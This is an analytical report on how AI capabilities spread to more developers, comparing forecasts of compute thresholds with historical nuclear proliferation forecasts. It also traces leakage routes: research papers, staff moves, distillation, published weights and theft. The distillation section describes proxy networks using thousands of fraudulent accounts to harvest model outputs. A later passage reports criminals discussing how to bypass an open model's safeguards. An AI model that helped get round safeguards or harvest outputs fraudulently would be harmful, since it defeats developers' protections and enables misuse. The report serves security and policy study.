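Because estimates for individual score levels ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold, one critic in the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* called the method unreliable. The critic blamed two models that had used unusually large amounts of compute, but withdrew that point after a rerun without them gave 16-fold and 44-fold. A harder objection to answer is that developers may have tuned the later models more closely to the benchmarks. Even so, the critic's own forecast for one score level implied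 a fall of about 13-fold in a year, so the two sides disagreed less than it seemed.

Other estimates are lower. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5-fold a year, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites about sixfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates about ninefold among the models with the most efficient algorithms, with a range of 3 to 40.

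Researchers also disagree about how much of this progress is available to someone without much compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. In Epoch AI's account of the experiments, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM at 10^15 operations and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 operations gives a more than 20,000-fold gain. Most of that gain comes from two changes, the transformer itself and a better balance between model size and training data. On this view, much of what looks like a series of new inventions is the growing benefit of using a few old ones at larger scale.

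*Rethinking LLM Advancement* found a similar split in experiments with small models. Techniques that depend on large compute made them worse, while techniques that work at any scale, when combined, improved efficiency by up to 3.5 times.

Epoch AI is not fully convinced, because the transformer experiments stopped at 10^18 operations and the result for 10^23 is an extrapolation over five orders of magnitude. The experiments also left out better data and post-training, and Epoch AI thinks better data explains a large part of the progress. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of its teacher model's ability with 3% of the training compute.

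This dispute affects how many small organisations will ever reach a past capability. If most gains depend on scale, costs fall quickly while training runs are large and more slowly as they shrink, so the capability may stay with well-funded companies for longer. If data matters more, anyone who gets good data or a stronger model's outputs can benefit, even on a small budget. Both explanations are probably partly right, but nobody has run the large experiments needed to show how much each one matters.

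### Why leaders stay ahead as access widens

Cheaper training helps small developers and large ones at the same time, through the access and performance effects that Pilz and colleagues describe.

Suppose a dangerous capability first takes $1 billion of training compute, and efficiency improves fourfold a year. The access effect lets a developer that can spend $100 million reach it after about 20 months, and one that can spend $1 million after about five years. The performance effect means that after 20 months the leader's $1 billion also buys ten times as much effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods) as it did at first, so the leader can build something the $100 million developer cannot. The leader still has ten times that developer's effective compute, or about 80 times if the leader has also raised its spending 3.5-fold a year while the other's has stayed flat.

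Some improvements mostly widen access, and Epoch AI counts distillation among them. The new design features of DeepSeek's V3, however, should improve even the largest models. Improvements like these give the leaders a reason to spend more. Spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms were rapidly becoming more efficient.

The two effects explain how many more developers can gain a past capability while only a few remain at the frontier. The $100 million developer in the example has the dangerous capability, even though it is further behind than ever by the 80-to-1 measure.

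### Current counts and forecasts

Nobody publishes a regular count of organisations able to reach a given capability. The nearest substitute is a count of models by training compute. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models that had probably taken at least 10^25 operations to train, the threshold in the EU AI Act. They came from 12 developers, including the Saudi oil company Aramco as well as the familiar AI companies. Another 22 models might also have reached the threshold.

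Two forecasts extend such counts. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected the total compute available for AI, assumed that developers would use 30% to 40% of it to train the models they release, and divided that share among large and small models in the same proportions as in 2017–2023. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) started instead from the cost of the largest training run. The ranges in the table are 90% intervals for Kumar and Manning, and run from a conservative to an aggressive scenario for Epoch AI.

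| Models counted | Forecast by | Date | Central figure | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above 10^25 operations | Kumar and Manning | End of 2028 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Above 10^26 operations | Epoch AI | Start of 2027 | about 30 | 10–80 |
| Above 10^26 operations | Kumar and Manning | End of 2028 | 81 | 45–148 |
| Above 10^26 operations | Epoch AI | 2030 | 235 | 61–528 |
| Within tenfold of the largest run | Kumar and Manning | Each year, 2025–2028 | 14–16 | 6–35 |
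| Within tenfold of the largest run | Epoch AI | 2030 | 11 | 3–56 |

The number of models above a fixed threshold grows several-fold in a few years, while the number near the frontier hardly changes. Both patterns are expected from the access and performance effects.

Estimating the number of organisations from the number of models requires a further guess. The 12 developers on Epoch AI's list had an average of 2.75 models each. At that ratio, 165 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028 would come from about 60 organisations. That is probably too many, because the total includes old models and established developers keep adding new ones. If each developer near the frontier releases two large models a year, 14 to 16 models would come from seven or eight developers. Epoch AI named seven companies known to have the hardware for large-scale training in 2025. Adding Anthropic, which was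 not among them, brings the total to eight.

A bigger problem is that compute is an imperfect measure of capability. DeepSeek is missing from the list of 12 organisations above 10^25 operations because, by Epoch AI's estimate, R1 took only about 4 × 10^24. Yet R1 had just matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics. This error grows every year as training becomes more efficient. If a danger arises at a fixed level of capability, the forecasts are therefore closer to a minimum for how many organisations could build it, at least once that level is well behind the frontier.

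### Money and chips at the frontier

Staying at the frontier is becoming more expensive, while past capabilities are becoming cheaper. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the cost of training frontier models is rising 3.5-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* projects that the largest training runs will cost over $1 billion by 2027 if the trend holds. *Sovereign by necessity?* puts the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at nearly $40 billion. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

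Few followers can match this. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai), combined. Greater efficiency closes the gap only if it helps followers more than leaders. Epoch AI doubts that followers invent better methods faster than leaders do, and notes that leaders can also copy published methods. Distillation favours followers, but Epoch AI tentatively guesses that it reduces the compute they need by a factor of several, which is less than the tenfold gap.

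By a rough calculation, developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute can still be only months behind. Suppose their training compute grows fivefold a year, as it does at the frontier, and catch-up efficiency improves twentyfold a year. The combined gain is a hundredfold a year, which makes up a tenfold gap in six months. If efficiency improves only threefold a year, the combined gain is fifteenfold and catching up takes about ten months. Those times are close to the lags of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. If tuning to public tests makes followers look closer than they are, it has probably also inflated the fastest estimates of catch-up progress, since MIRI relied on widely used benchmarks.

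Chips are as concentrated as money. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of that, about 105,000 H100s' worth. Chinese developers can also rent chips abroad or obtain smuggled ones, so one site does not represent the whole country's capacity. Still, the comparison suggests that they would find it hard to match the largest American training runs.

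Chip concentration is a much weaker guide to how many organisations can reproduce past capabilities. Training DeepSeek's V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on a version of the H100. In theory, a site with Horinger's capacity could do that in a little over a day. Chip concentration therefore limits the number of frontier developers for now, but governments can no longer rely on it to keep a 2024 capability scarce.

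### What the training bill leaves out

Published training costs usually cover only the final run, as R1's did. MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute for experiments than for final runs, according to Epoch AI, so even followers that learn from the leaders' methods have to find out what works. They also need researchers. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. OpenAI and Anthropic also spend billions of dollars on data.

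Staff and data costs need not fall along with the price of compute. Suppose the $100 million model also required $20 million for these, and that this part never gets cheaper. After three years at the fourfold rate, the compute bill has fallen 64-fold to $1.6 million, but the total has fallen less than sixfold, from $120 million to $21.6 million. Far fewer organisations have $20 million and a capable team than have $1.6 million.

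Not every follower starts from nothing. A team that only adds training to a downloaded base model needs far fewer staff and much less data than one that trains a model from scratch, but it depends on another developer having published a suitable model.

All the rates above come from the past, and AI systems are now doing part of the research. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) simulated whether this could make progress accelerate without additional chips or researchers. Progress accelerated in 49% of the simulations, and the rate of efficiency progress accounted for more of the uncertainty than all the other inputs combined. The leaders might benefit first, because they have the best models and the most chips to run them on. If the new methods spread, followers would also catch up sooner, and every date in the cost table would be too late.

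### Running and altering a downloaded model

Running a model takes far less hardware than training it. *The Closing Window* estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run.

The largest open-weight models are still too big for an ordinary computer. Their weights take up about a terabyte, and an H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone fill 13 chips. Two standard eight-chip servers would be enough. At the 2025 price of about $26,000 each, the 16 chips would cost roughly $416,000, not counting the rest of the equipment. Renting them at the $2 per chip per hour that DeepSeek assumed for R1 would cost $32 an hour, or about $45 if prices were 40% higher. An individual could pay that for a weekend, though the company renting out the chips might notice what they were doing.

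The cost is also falling. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of running a model at a given level of benchmark performance falls by a factor of five to ten each year.

The skill is not rare either. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) places people who can run models on their own hardware in an "intermediate" tier, well below the "pioneers" who make technical breakthroughs. Luong's *Two Loops* (2026) reports that developers had published over 100,000 altered versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face by March 2026. This figure doesn't measure the number of organisations, because one user can upload many versions and others never upload theirs, and many of the altered models are probably small. Even so, it makes an estimate in the thousands look cautious.

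Most of these people don't want to hurt anyone, so the average p in the formula is far lower for them than for a list of rival laboratories. The risk of misuse comes from the small number who do. The cost model can predict when a tenth or a fiftieth organisation will be able to train a dangerous model, but the number of people who can use one may jump from dozens to thousands on the day any of those organisations publishes its weights.

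## Checking the estimate against nuclear proliferation forecasts

The best-documented forecasts of how far a dangerous capability would spread are those for nuclear weapons. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009) reviewed six decades of these forecasts and found that most were far too pessimistic. If AI forecasters are making the same mistakes, the number of capable developers may grow more slowly than estimated in the last section.

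### The forecasts and the outcome

During the 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy warned that 10, 15 or 20 nations would have "a nuclear capacity" by the end of 1964 (Miller Center, *Debate with Richard Nixon in New York and Los Angeles*, 1960). As president, he feared there might be 10 nuclear powers instead of four by 1970, and 15 or 20 by 1975 (Kennedy, *The President's News Conference*, 1963). In 1966 the British scholar Leonard Beaton thought the number could reach 32 by 1995.

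| Forecast | Date forecast | Nuclear powers expected | Actual number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kennedy's debate, 1960 | End of 1964 | 10 to 20 | 5 |
| Kennedy's news conference, 1963 | 1970 | 10 | 6 |
| Kennedy's news conference, 1963 | 1975 | 15 or 20 | 7 |
| Beaton, 1966 | 1995 | Up to 32 | 8 |

The United States built the bomb in 1945. The first tests by other countries followed in the Soviet Union (1949), Britain (1952), France (1960) and China (1964). Israel had weapons by 1967 but never announced them. India tested a device in 1974, and Pakistan had the capability by the end of the Cold War. North Korea tested in 2006 and is the last known addition, bringing today's total to nine. South Africa built six weapons and later dismantled them.

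Some of these dates are debatable. India called its 1974 test peaceful and did not declare itself a nuclear power until 1998. Montgomery and Sagan (2009), in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, complain that researchers rarely check whether their findings hold under different dates. The findings here do hold, since counting India from 1998 would make the forecasts look even worse.

Kennedy's totals included the four existing nuclear powers, although Yusuf treats the totals as counts of new states. The 1963 figures therefore implied six new nuclear states by 1970 and 11 to 16 by 1975. The actual numbers were two and three, so Kennedy's figures were too high by a factor of roughly three to five. But Kennedy was describing what might happen if talks on a nuclear test ban failed, and later that year the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to a partial ban. The forecast was partly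 a warning, and nobody can say how many countries would have built the bomb if governments had ignored it.

Secret American intelligence estimates were often better. In 1957 analysts judged that up to ten countries had the potential to make nuclear weapons and were nearly certain that a growing number would have them within a decade, according to the National Security Archive's *National Intelligence Estimates of the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* (2005). By 1961 they were distinguishing countries that had decided to build a bomb from those that could. In June 1963, three months after Kennedy's news conference, they concluded that nuclear weapons would not spread widely over the next ten years. In October 1964 they gave India a better than even chance of deciding to build them and thought Sweden, Japan and West Germany were unlikely to do so, according to Burr's *Declassified 1964 National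 Intelligence Estimate Predicts India's Bomb But Not Israel's* (2012).

Forecasts became pessimistic again after India's test. In 1975 the CIA named ten more countries with both the potential and the incentive to develop nuclear explosives, but only Pakistan and South Africa went on to develop them.

### Why most forecasts were too high

The most common mistake was to assume that countries able to build the bomb would do so. In 1960 Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote that every country able to build one had so far done so. That was already doubtful, since Beaton and a co-author judged that Canada, which had no bomb, had been able to build one since 1957.

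In February 1963, Defence Secretary Robert McNamara sent President Kennedy a secret memorandum estimating how soon various countries could test a nuclear weapon and how much they wanted one. The memorandum shows how much intent matters. *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (Lavoy, 2004) reproduces the figures, and the last column here adds what happened.

| Country | Years needed for a first test | Motivation | Outcome |
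| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | 0–1 | High | Tested in 1964 |
| Canada | 1–2 | Very low | Never built one |
| Sweden | 2–3 | Unclear | Never built one |
| Israel | 2–3 | Moderate to high | Had weapons by 1967 |
| West Germany | 4–5 | Moderate | Never built one |
| India | 4–5 | Low, but depends on China | Tested in 1974 |
| Italy | 5–6 | Low | Never built one |
| Japan | 5–6 | Very low, but depends on China | Never built one |
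| Egypt | Over 10 | Moderate to high | Gave up |

Eight of these countries could have tested a weapon within six years, but only three ever tested one or built one in secret. China and Israel, the two capable countries with the strongest motivation, both built weapons. Egypt had the motivation but couldn't build a weapon itself. It asked the Soviet Union and China for weapons, and both refused.

Alliances weakened the motive to build nuclear weapons. West Germany, Japan, Canada and Australia could rely on American protection, and analysts in 1960 expected them to prefer it to weapons of their own as long as it remained credible. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, added a legal promise not to acquire such weapons, along with international inspections. By 1985 American intelligence had concluded that developing countries had weaker incentives to build the bomb than it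 once thought, and that the drawbacks had grown while the expected gains had shrunk. But inspections had limits, and India made its 1974 nuclear device in supposedly peaceful facilities.

Money was less of an obstacle than getting plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The 1963 estimate put a minimal programme, making two bombs a year, at no more than $180 million, or slightly under $1 billion in 2005 dollars. In 1964 analysts thought Israel would need two years to build a plant to separate plutonium and two more to make a bomb that an aircraft could carry.

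Some countries also abandoned nuclear weapons or their efforts to build them. Sweden ran a covert weapons research programme for years without building a bomb. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons they had inherited, and Libya ended its programme in 2003.

The forecasters may also have reinforced one another's errors. Pelopidas (2011), in *Oracles of Proliferation*, argues that American experts and policymakers shared a single view of the nuclear past and future, the "proliferation paradigm". Agreement among people who start from the same assumptions is weak evidence. Agreement among AI forecasts calls for the same caution, because many of them rely on the same few years of data about training compute.

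### Countries that moved faster than expected

Forecasters also underestimated the speed of proliferation. In August 1949, a CIA report still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union tested one five days later.

The forecasts for China failed in a more complicated way. In 1960 analysts correctly expected a test between 1962 and 1964, but two years later they thought it might come several years after 1963, because Soviet help had slowed. They also expected a plutonium bomb, but China used enriched uranium, which they had not expected to be ready before 1966.

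In 1964 the analysts judged that Israel had probably not decided to develop nuclear weapons, although its prime minister had made the basic decision two years earlier. In 1966 they thought South Africa would need substantial outside help, but it needed less than they expected. Almost nobody foresaw India's 1998 nuclear tests.

According to Yusuf, every country that built nuclear weapons had been on the forecasters' lists. The forecasters named too many candidates and still misjudged how quickly the determined ones would move. A forecast of AI developers could go wrong in the same way, by overestimating how many will follow the leaders and predicting too late a date for the first serious follower.

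### What carries over to AI

The difference between ability and intent matters for AI as it does for nuclear weapons. Many companies could afford to train a model as good as the best of 2023, but few have a reason to when they can rent or download a better one. They are a little like American allies that have less reason to build nuclear weapons because the United States protects them with its own. If the leading developers stop selling access to their best models, some governments and companies may decide to build their own, so restricting release could increase the number of developers. The nuclear record is only suggestive evidence for this.

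The biggest difference is that AI models can be copied. One country's nuclear test can give a rival a reason to build a bomb, as American analysts expected an Indian bomb to do for Pakistan, but the rival must still build its own, and every additional bomb requires more plutonium or uranium. When a developer publishes a model's weights, everyone who downloads them has the capability at almost no cost.

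Commercial demand also spreads AI. Governments built nuclear weapons for security and prestige, and there was no mass market for them, whereas AI developers make money by getting as many people as possible to use their models. Many developers are private companies, and many of the people who could misuse a model are individuals. A security guarantee gives neither group a reason to hold back, and a treaty constrains them only if their governments enforce it.

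Advanced chips are the closest equivalent to enriched uranium, because they are hard to make and come from very few suppliers. But the amount of uranium needed to build a bomb stays roughly the same over time, while the number of chips needed for a given AI capability keeps falling.

### The dispute over the analogy

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI at the time, is the best-known strategy built on the comparison. They compare AI to nuclear, chemical and biological technologies, which have civilian uses but can also cause mass destruction. Their plan combines deterrence between major powers, nonproliferation aimed at terrorists and small pariah states, and measures to make countries more competitive.

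The deterrence part is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one state races to build an AI system that would let it dominate the others, its rivals have a reason to sabotage the project, because they are in danger whether that state succeeds or loses control of the system. They could begin with spying and secret interference in training, then move to open cyberattacks and finally to physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe this threat of sabotage already exists, because large data centres are hard to protect. To stop it from leading to war, they recommend that states make clear in advance how they would respond, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections.

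MAIM might restrain a few governments at the frontier, where loss of control is most likely to begin. But it has to work earlier than nuclear deterrence, which deters states from using weapons they already have. MAIM has to deter a state from finishing a system, so rivals would have to notice the project in time and judge correctly how close it was to success.

The strategy for keeping frontier AI from terrorists and pariah states is to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that names the buyer, owners would report every resale, and inspectors would check the chips' locations against the records. Software built into the chips could work out which country they were in and disable any that had been smuggled. Developers would also protect their model weights from theft and build safeguards against misuse into their models.

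Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang justify focusing on chips by citing a correlation of over 95% between training compute and performance on standard tests. This correlation is a good argument for controls at the frontier but a much weaker one for trying to keep older capabilities scarce.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) rejects the comparison on the grounds that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, no input to it is as easy to withhold as uranium, and its strategic value rises gradually. The article argues that even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while a mediocre AI model does not. This last point is sound for military competition and other dangers that depend on relative capability, but weaker for dangers that arise once a model reaches a fixed level of capability, such as being able to help someone make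 a pathogen. The article recommends standards bodies like those for aviation and telecommunications, and accepts that export controls can gain time.

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out that nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and were enforceable partly because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck. To get the same result with AI, they argue, governments would have to restrict open-weight models and perhaps paid access to closed ones, and a single advance that made training cheaper could still undo the effort. They would rather spend money on resilience, such as securing hospitals' computers and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

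The critics are right that nothing in AI is as easy to control as uranium. But nuclear weapons also spread slowly because some countries that could have built them, such as Canada, Sweden and Japan, chose not to. Persuasion and guarantees can work when a few dozen governments make the decisions, and they might work on a handful of frontier developers. They are much less promising when thousands of people can download a dangerous model and misuse by just one of them is enough to cause harm.

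### How far to move the estimate

The nuclear record supports the estimate of seven or eight developers near the frontier. Almost all forecasters correctly expected that newer nuclear powers would not match the American and Soviet arsenals.

Kennedy's overestimate of nuclear proliferation gives some reason to lower the estimate of how many organisations will train large models of their own. The rough upper figure was 60 organisations training models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, up from 12 in mid-2025. If that forecast exaggerates the number of newcomers as much as Kennedy's did, the 48 newcomers become 10 to 16, and the total is between 22 and 28. This range is better used as a low estimate than as a replacement for the original figure, because Kennedy was guessing which countries would want the bomb, while the AI forecasts extend a record of models that developers have trained.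 The AI forecasts also leave out efficient developers, as the count of 12 left out DeepSeek.

The estimate of when the next capable developer will appear should not be moved later. The Soviet bomb came almost four years before the date the CIA considered most probable, and a well-funded AI company can be as determined as the Soviet Union was.

The estimate that thousands of people could run or alter a published model should not come down either. These people do not need their own programme, and most of what kept governments from building nuclear weapons would not stop someone from downloading a file.

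## Tracing how know-how leaves the leading labs

A country that wanted nuclear weapons still had to build its own, but an AI developer can get anything from a one-line idea to a finished model from a leading lab. The lab's caution keeps a capability scarce for less time when other developers have less work left to do.

### Published research and the news that something works

Research papers spread ideas and often methods. Epoch AI notes that modern transformer-based language models, reasoning models and scaling laws (formulas that predict how performance improves with compute) all came from OpenAI and Google. Anyone can read a paper the day it appears, but applying it takes longer. Even if a trailing lab understood a new method immediately, it might need three months for a new training run while the leaders continued to make progress.

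Leading labs can stop publishing their methods, as OpenAI did with o1. But they then lose criticism from outside researchers, and followers can still publish whatever they work out themselves.

Competitors also learn from the fact that something works. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, because other runners soon ran a mile in under four minutes after Roger Bannister first did it in 1954. Its main example is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team knew the general design but not the training methods. Within seven months it had built a program that scored 80.3% on a measure of accuracy, against AlphaFold 2's 90.2%, probably with less computation. Epoch AI has also heard, only by word of mouth, that Anthropic rebuilt a reasoning model about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1.

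This news spreads immediately unless the leader also hides its results, at the cost of sales and public warning.

### Staff who change jobs

People carry knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, examines how such knowledge leaks. Some of the most valuable ideas are so compact that they could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party, and a new employee could explain one on their first day.

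There is little evidence on how much this helps followers. Epoch AI notes that researchers have moved from OpenAI to smaller companies such as France's Mistral AI, but others have moved the opposite way, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. It also cites an economic study in which a company's market value rose by 2% to 3% when other firms working on similar technology raised their research spending by 10%. Epoch AI doubts that spillovers of this size could make up for a tenfold gap in compute, but market value is only a loose guide to technical ability, so the study can't settle how much followers gain.

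Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalisation as the main remedy, where employees see only what they need for their own work. They describe five levels of protection. The first two are ordinary good practice, and the third adds measures such as programmes to detect disloyal insiders. The top two could require isolated buildings, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Those rules would slow research and could make it harder for a careful leading lab to share safety methods it wants others to adopt.

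### How distillation works

Distillation gives a follower data to train its own model. In the original technique, a "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a "teacher" model assigns to every possible next token. Public services do not reveal those probabilities, so outsiders train on the teacher's text instead. The process has five steps.

1. Get access. Anthropic does not sell its Claude models in China, so developers there go through proxy services that resell access. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time and mixed the harvesting with ordinary customers' requests.
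2. Collect outputs. The developer sends the teacher a great many tasks in the areas it wants to improve. It especially wants the teacher's reasoning, which leaders usually hide, so some developers ask the model to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer.
3. Filter. People or other models score the answers, discard the bad ones and sometimes translate or rewrite the rest.
4. Train. The developer fine-tunes the student to predict the teacher's text, token by token.
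5. Practise. The student attempts new tasks itself and improves through reinforcement learning.

A small Chinese project shows the middle steps. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 in 2024. The researchers translated the answers with another OpenAI model, assembled 10,750 examples in two languages and used them to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. They warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work.

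Experiments show that hiding a model's reasoning makes distillation less effective but does not stop it. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), a model with 3 billion parameters solved 3% of a set of school mathematics problems after training on questions and answers alone, and 52% to 55% after training on reasoning from models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. On harder competition problems, its score rose only from 11% to between 12% and 16%. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article by 许 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports Anthropic's test of distillation from its own Claude Opus 4.8. The student model scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, the test of software repairs, after learning from full reasoning, and 71.8% after learning from summaries.

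After step 4, the follower still has much to do. Reinforcement learning needs compute, varied tasks, reliable ways to check answers, and attempts generated by the student itself. A student that has only imitated its teacher also tends to fail on long tasks, as *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out. One mistake can put it in a situation its examples never covered, where it is more likely to make another. Benchmark scores may not reveal this weakness. It may explain why GLM-5.2 failed to finish the UK AI Security Institute's long simulated attack, although the model may simply have lacked the hacking skill.

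### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June, the company told American senators that Alibaba had used another 25,000 accounts between April and June, as reported by Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*. The last column of the table assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, a range that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert used in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

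| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude | Approximate tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1.5–4 billion |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | 34–85 billion |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 130–325 billion |
| Alibaba | Nearly 29 million | 290–720 billion |

Anthropic says it traced the first three campaigns through internet addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. Anthropic released a new Claude model while it was still watching MiniMax's campaign, and MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Outsiders cannot check these findings, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses.

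In September, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), made broader accusations in a joint advisory that named those four companies as well as StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies say that the six extracted billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's awareness, and that distillation is the core of the companies' strategy.

The advisory's account of DeepSeek has weaknesses. It lists 12 models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Several, including Claude 3.7 and GPT-5, came out after R1's release in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but GPT-5 did not come out until August. The list also omits o1, the model whose hidden reasoning OpenAI accused DeepSeek of copying. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to reason without any worked examples, so DeepSeek did not need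 o1's reasoning to get that far, though it may still have used some.

China's foreign ministry called on the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited the country's progress to self-reliance, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). A US official told Reuters that at private talks in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but had made no concrete commitments. Distillation is not illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' outputs to build competitors.

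### How much of the catch-up distillation explains

Sources disagree about how much of the followers' progress comes from distillation. The US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

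Lambert thinks the amounts MiniMax and Moonshot collected could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, though he does not consider distillation crucial and calls DeepSeek's use of Claude negligible. But the amount of data collected is a poor guide to its effect. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek taught smaller models to reason with only about 4 billion tokens of examples. DeepSeek may also have collected much more from other companies' models than from Claude.

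In a later post, *How distillation is used today*, Lambert argues that distillation is becoming less important as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's final performance. He also disputes the advisory's claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, because he thinks Fable 5 probably came out too late to have had any effect.

Beren (2026) argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that distilled data mainly gives a model a starting point for reinforcement learning. Chinese companies could pay local experts to write similar material, Beren says, but they distil because it is cheaper and easier. Beren's employer, Zyphra, also distils from other companies' models, so the view is informed but not neutral.

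Epoch AI roughly estimates that distillation saves followers several times their compute, but probably not ten times. This seems the most reasonable estimate for now, though it rests on patchy evidence. The savings vary enormously between tests, and a distilled model may do well on the tests its makers chose and worse elsewhere. If Epoch AI is right, distillation explains a substantial part of how followers with far less compute stay within months of the frontier, but they must also have good methods of their own.

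Anthropic's new defences may provide a better test. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that the defences had cut the data harvested from Claude by 90% to 99%. If distillation is the followers' main source of progress and other leaders achieve similar cuts, the capability lag should grow noticeably. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the leaders by the usual lag that autumn, but Moonshot had probably gathered most of its training data before the defences took full effect.

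### Published weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, others can have the finished model as soon as they download it. Developers behind the leading labs do most of this publishing for models near the frontier. A security consultant said in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* that after Z.ai released GLM-5.2, criminals on Russian-language forums discussed how easily they could bypass its safeguards. The consultant added that much of the AI-generated malware seen so far was not very good.

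Developers can also use published models to train new ones. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* describes how the American company Thinking Machines used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to train its own model, Inkling. This was lawful, whereas the terms for GPT and Claude forbid equivalent use. If Moonshot did learn from Claude, some of Claude's skills may have reached an American competitor this way.

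A developer can close this route completely by keeping its weights private. Governments could ban publishing weights, but that would also take useful models away from researchers and businesses, and it would not remove existing copies.

### Stolen weights and stolen secrets

A thief who copies a leading developer's weights gets the finished model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented case of such theft as of December 2025, though it mentions other breaches, including an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. A skilled thief might leave no trace, so the lack of confirmed cases is only moderately reassuring.

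An ordinary employee with legitimate access can evidently take a large amount of secret material before anyone acts. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. While at Google, Ding copied thousands of pages about the company's AI chips and data-centre systems to a personal account and secretly worked with Chinese technology companies. The uploads began in 2022, and prosecutors did not bring charges until 2024.

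Stolen model weights are useful immediately, and the thief can remove the safeguards, so they pose an especially high risk of misuse. They would also give another organisation a frontier system, along with any misalignment it already had. A stolen method is useful only to someone with the chips and staff to apply it, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that the thief can reuse it in successive generations of models.

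RAND's earlier work, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues in 2024, concerned the protection of weights. It identified 38 distinct ways to attack them, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, and defined five security levels. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) summarises what each level can probably withstand:

| Level | Attackers it can probably stop |
| --- | --- |
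| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
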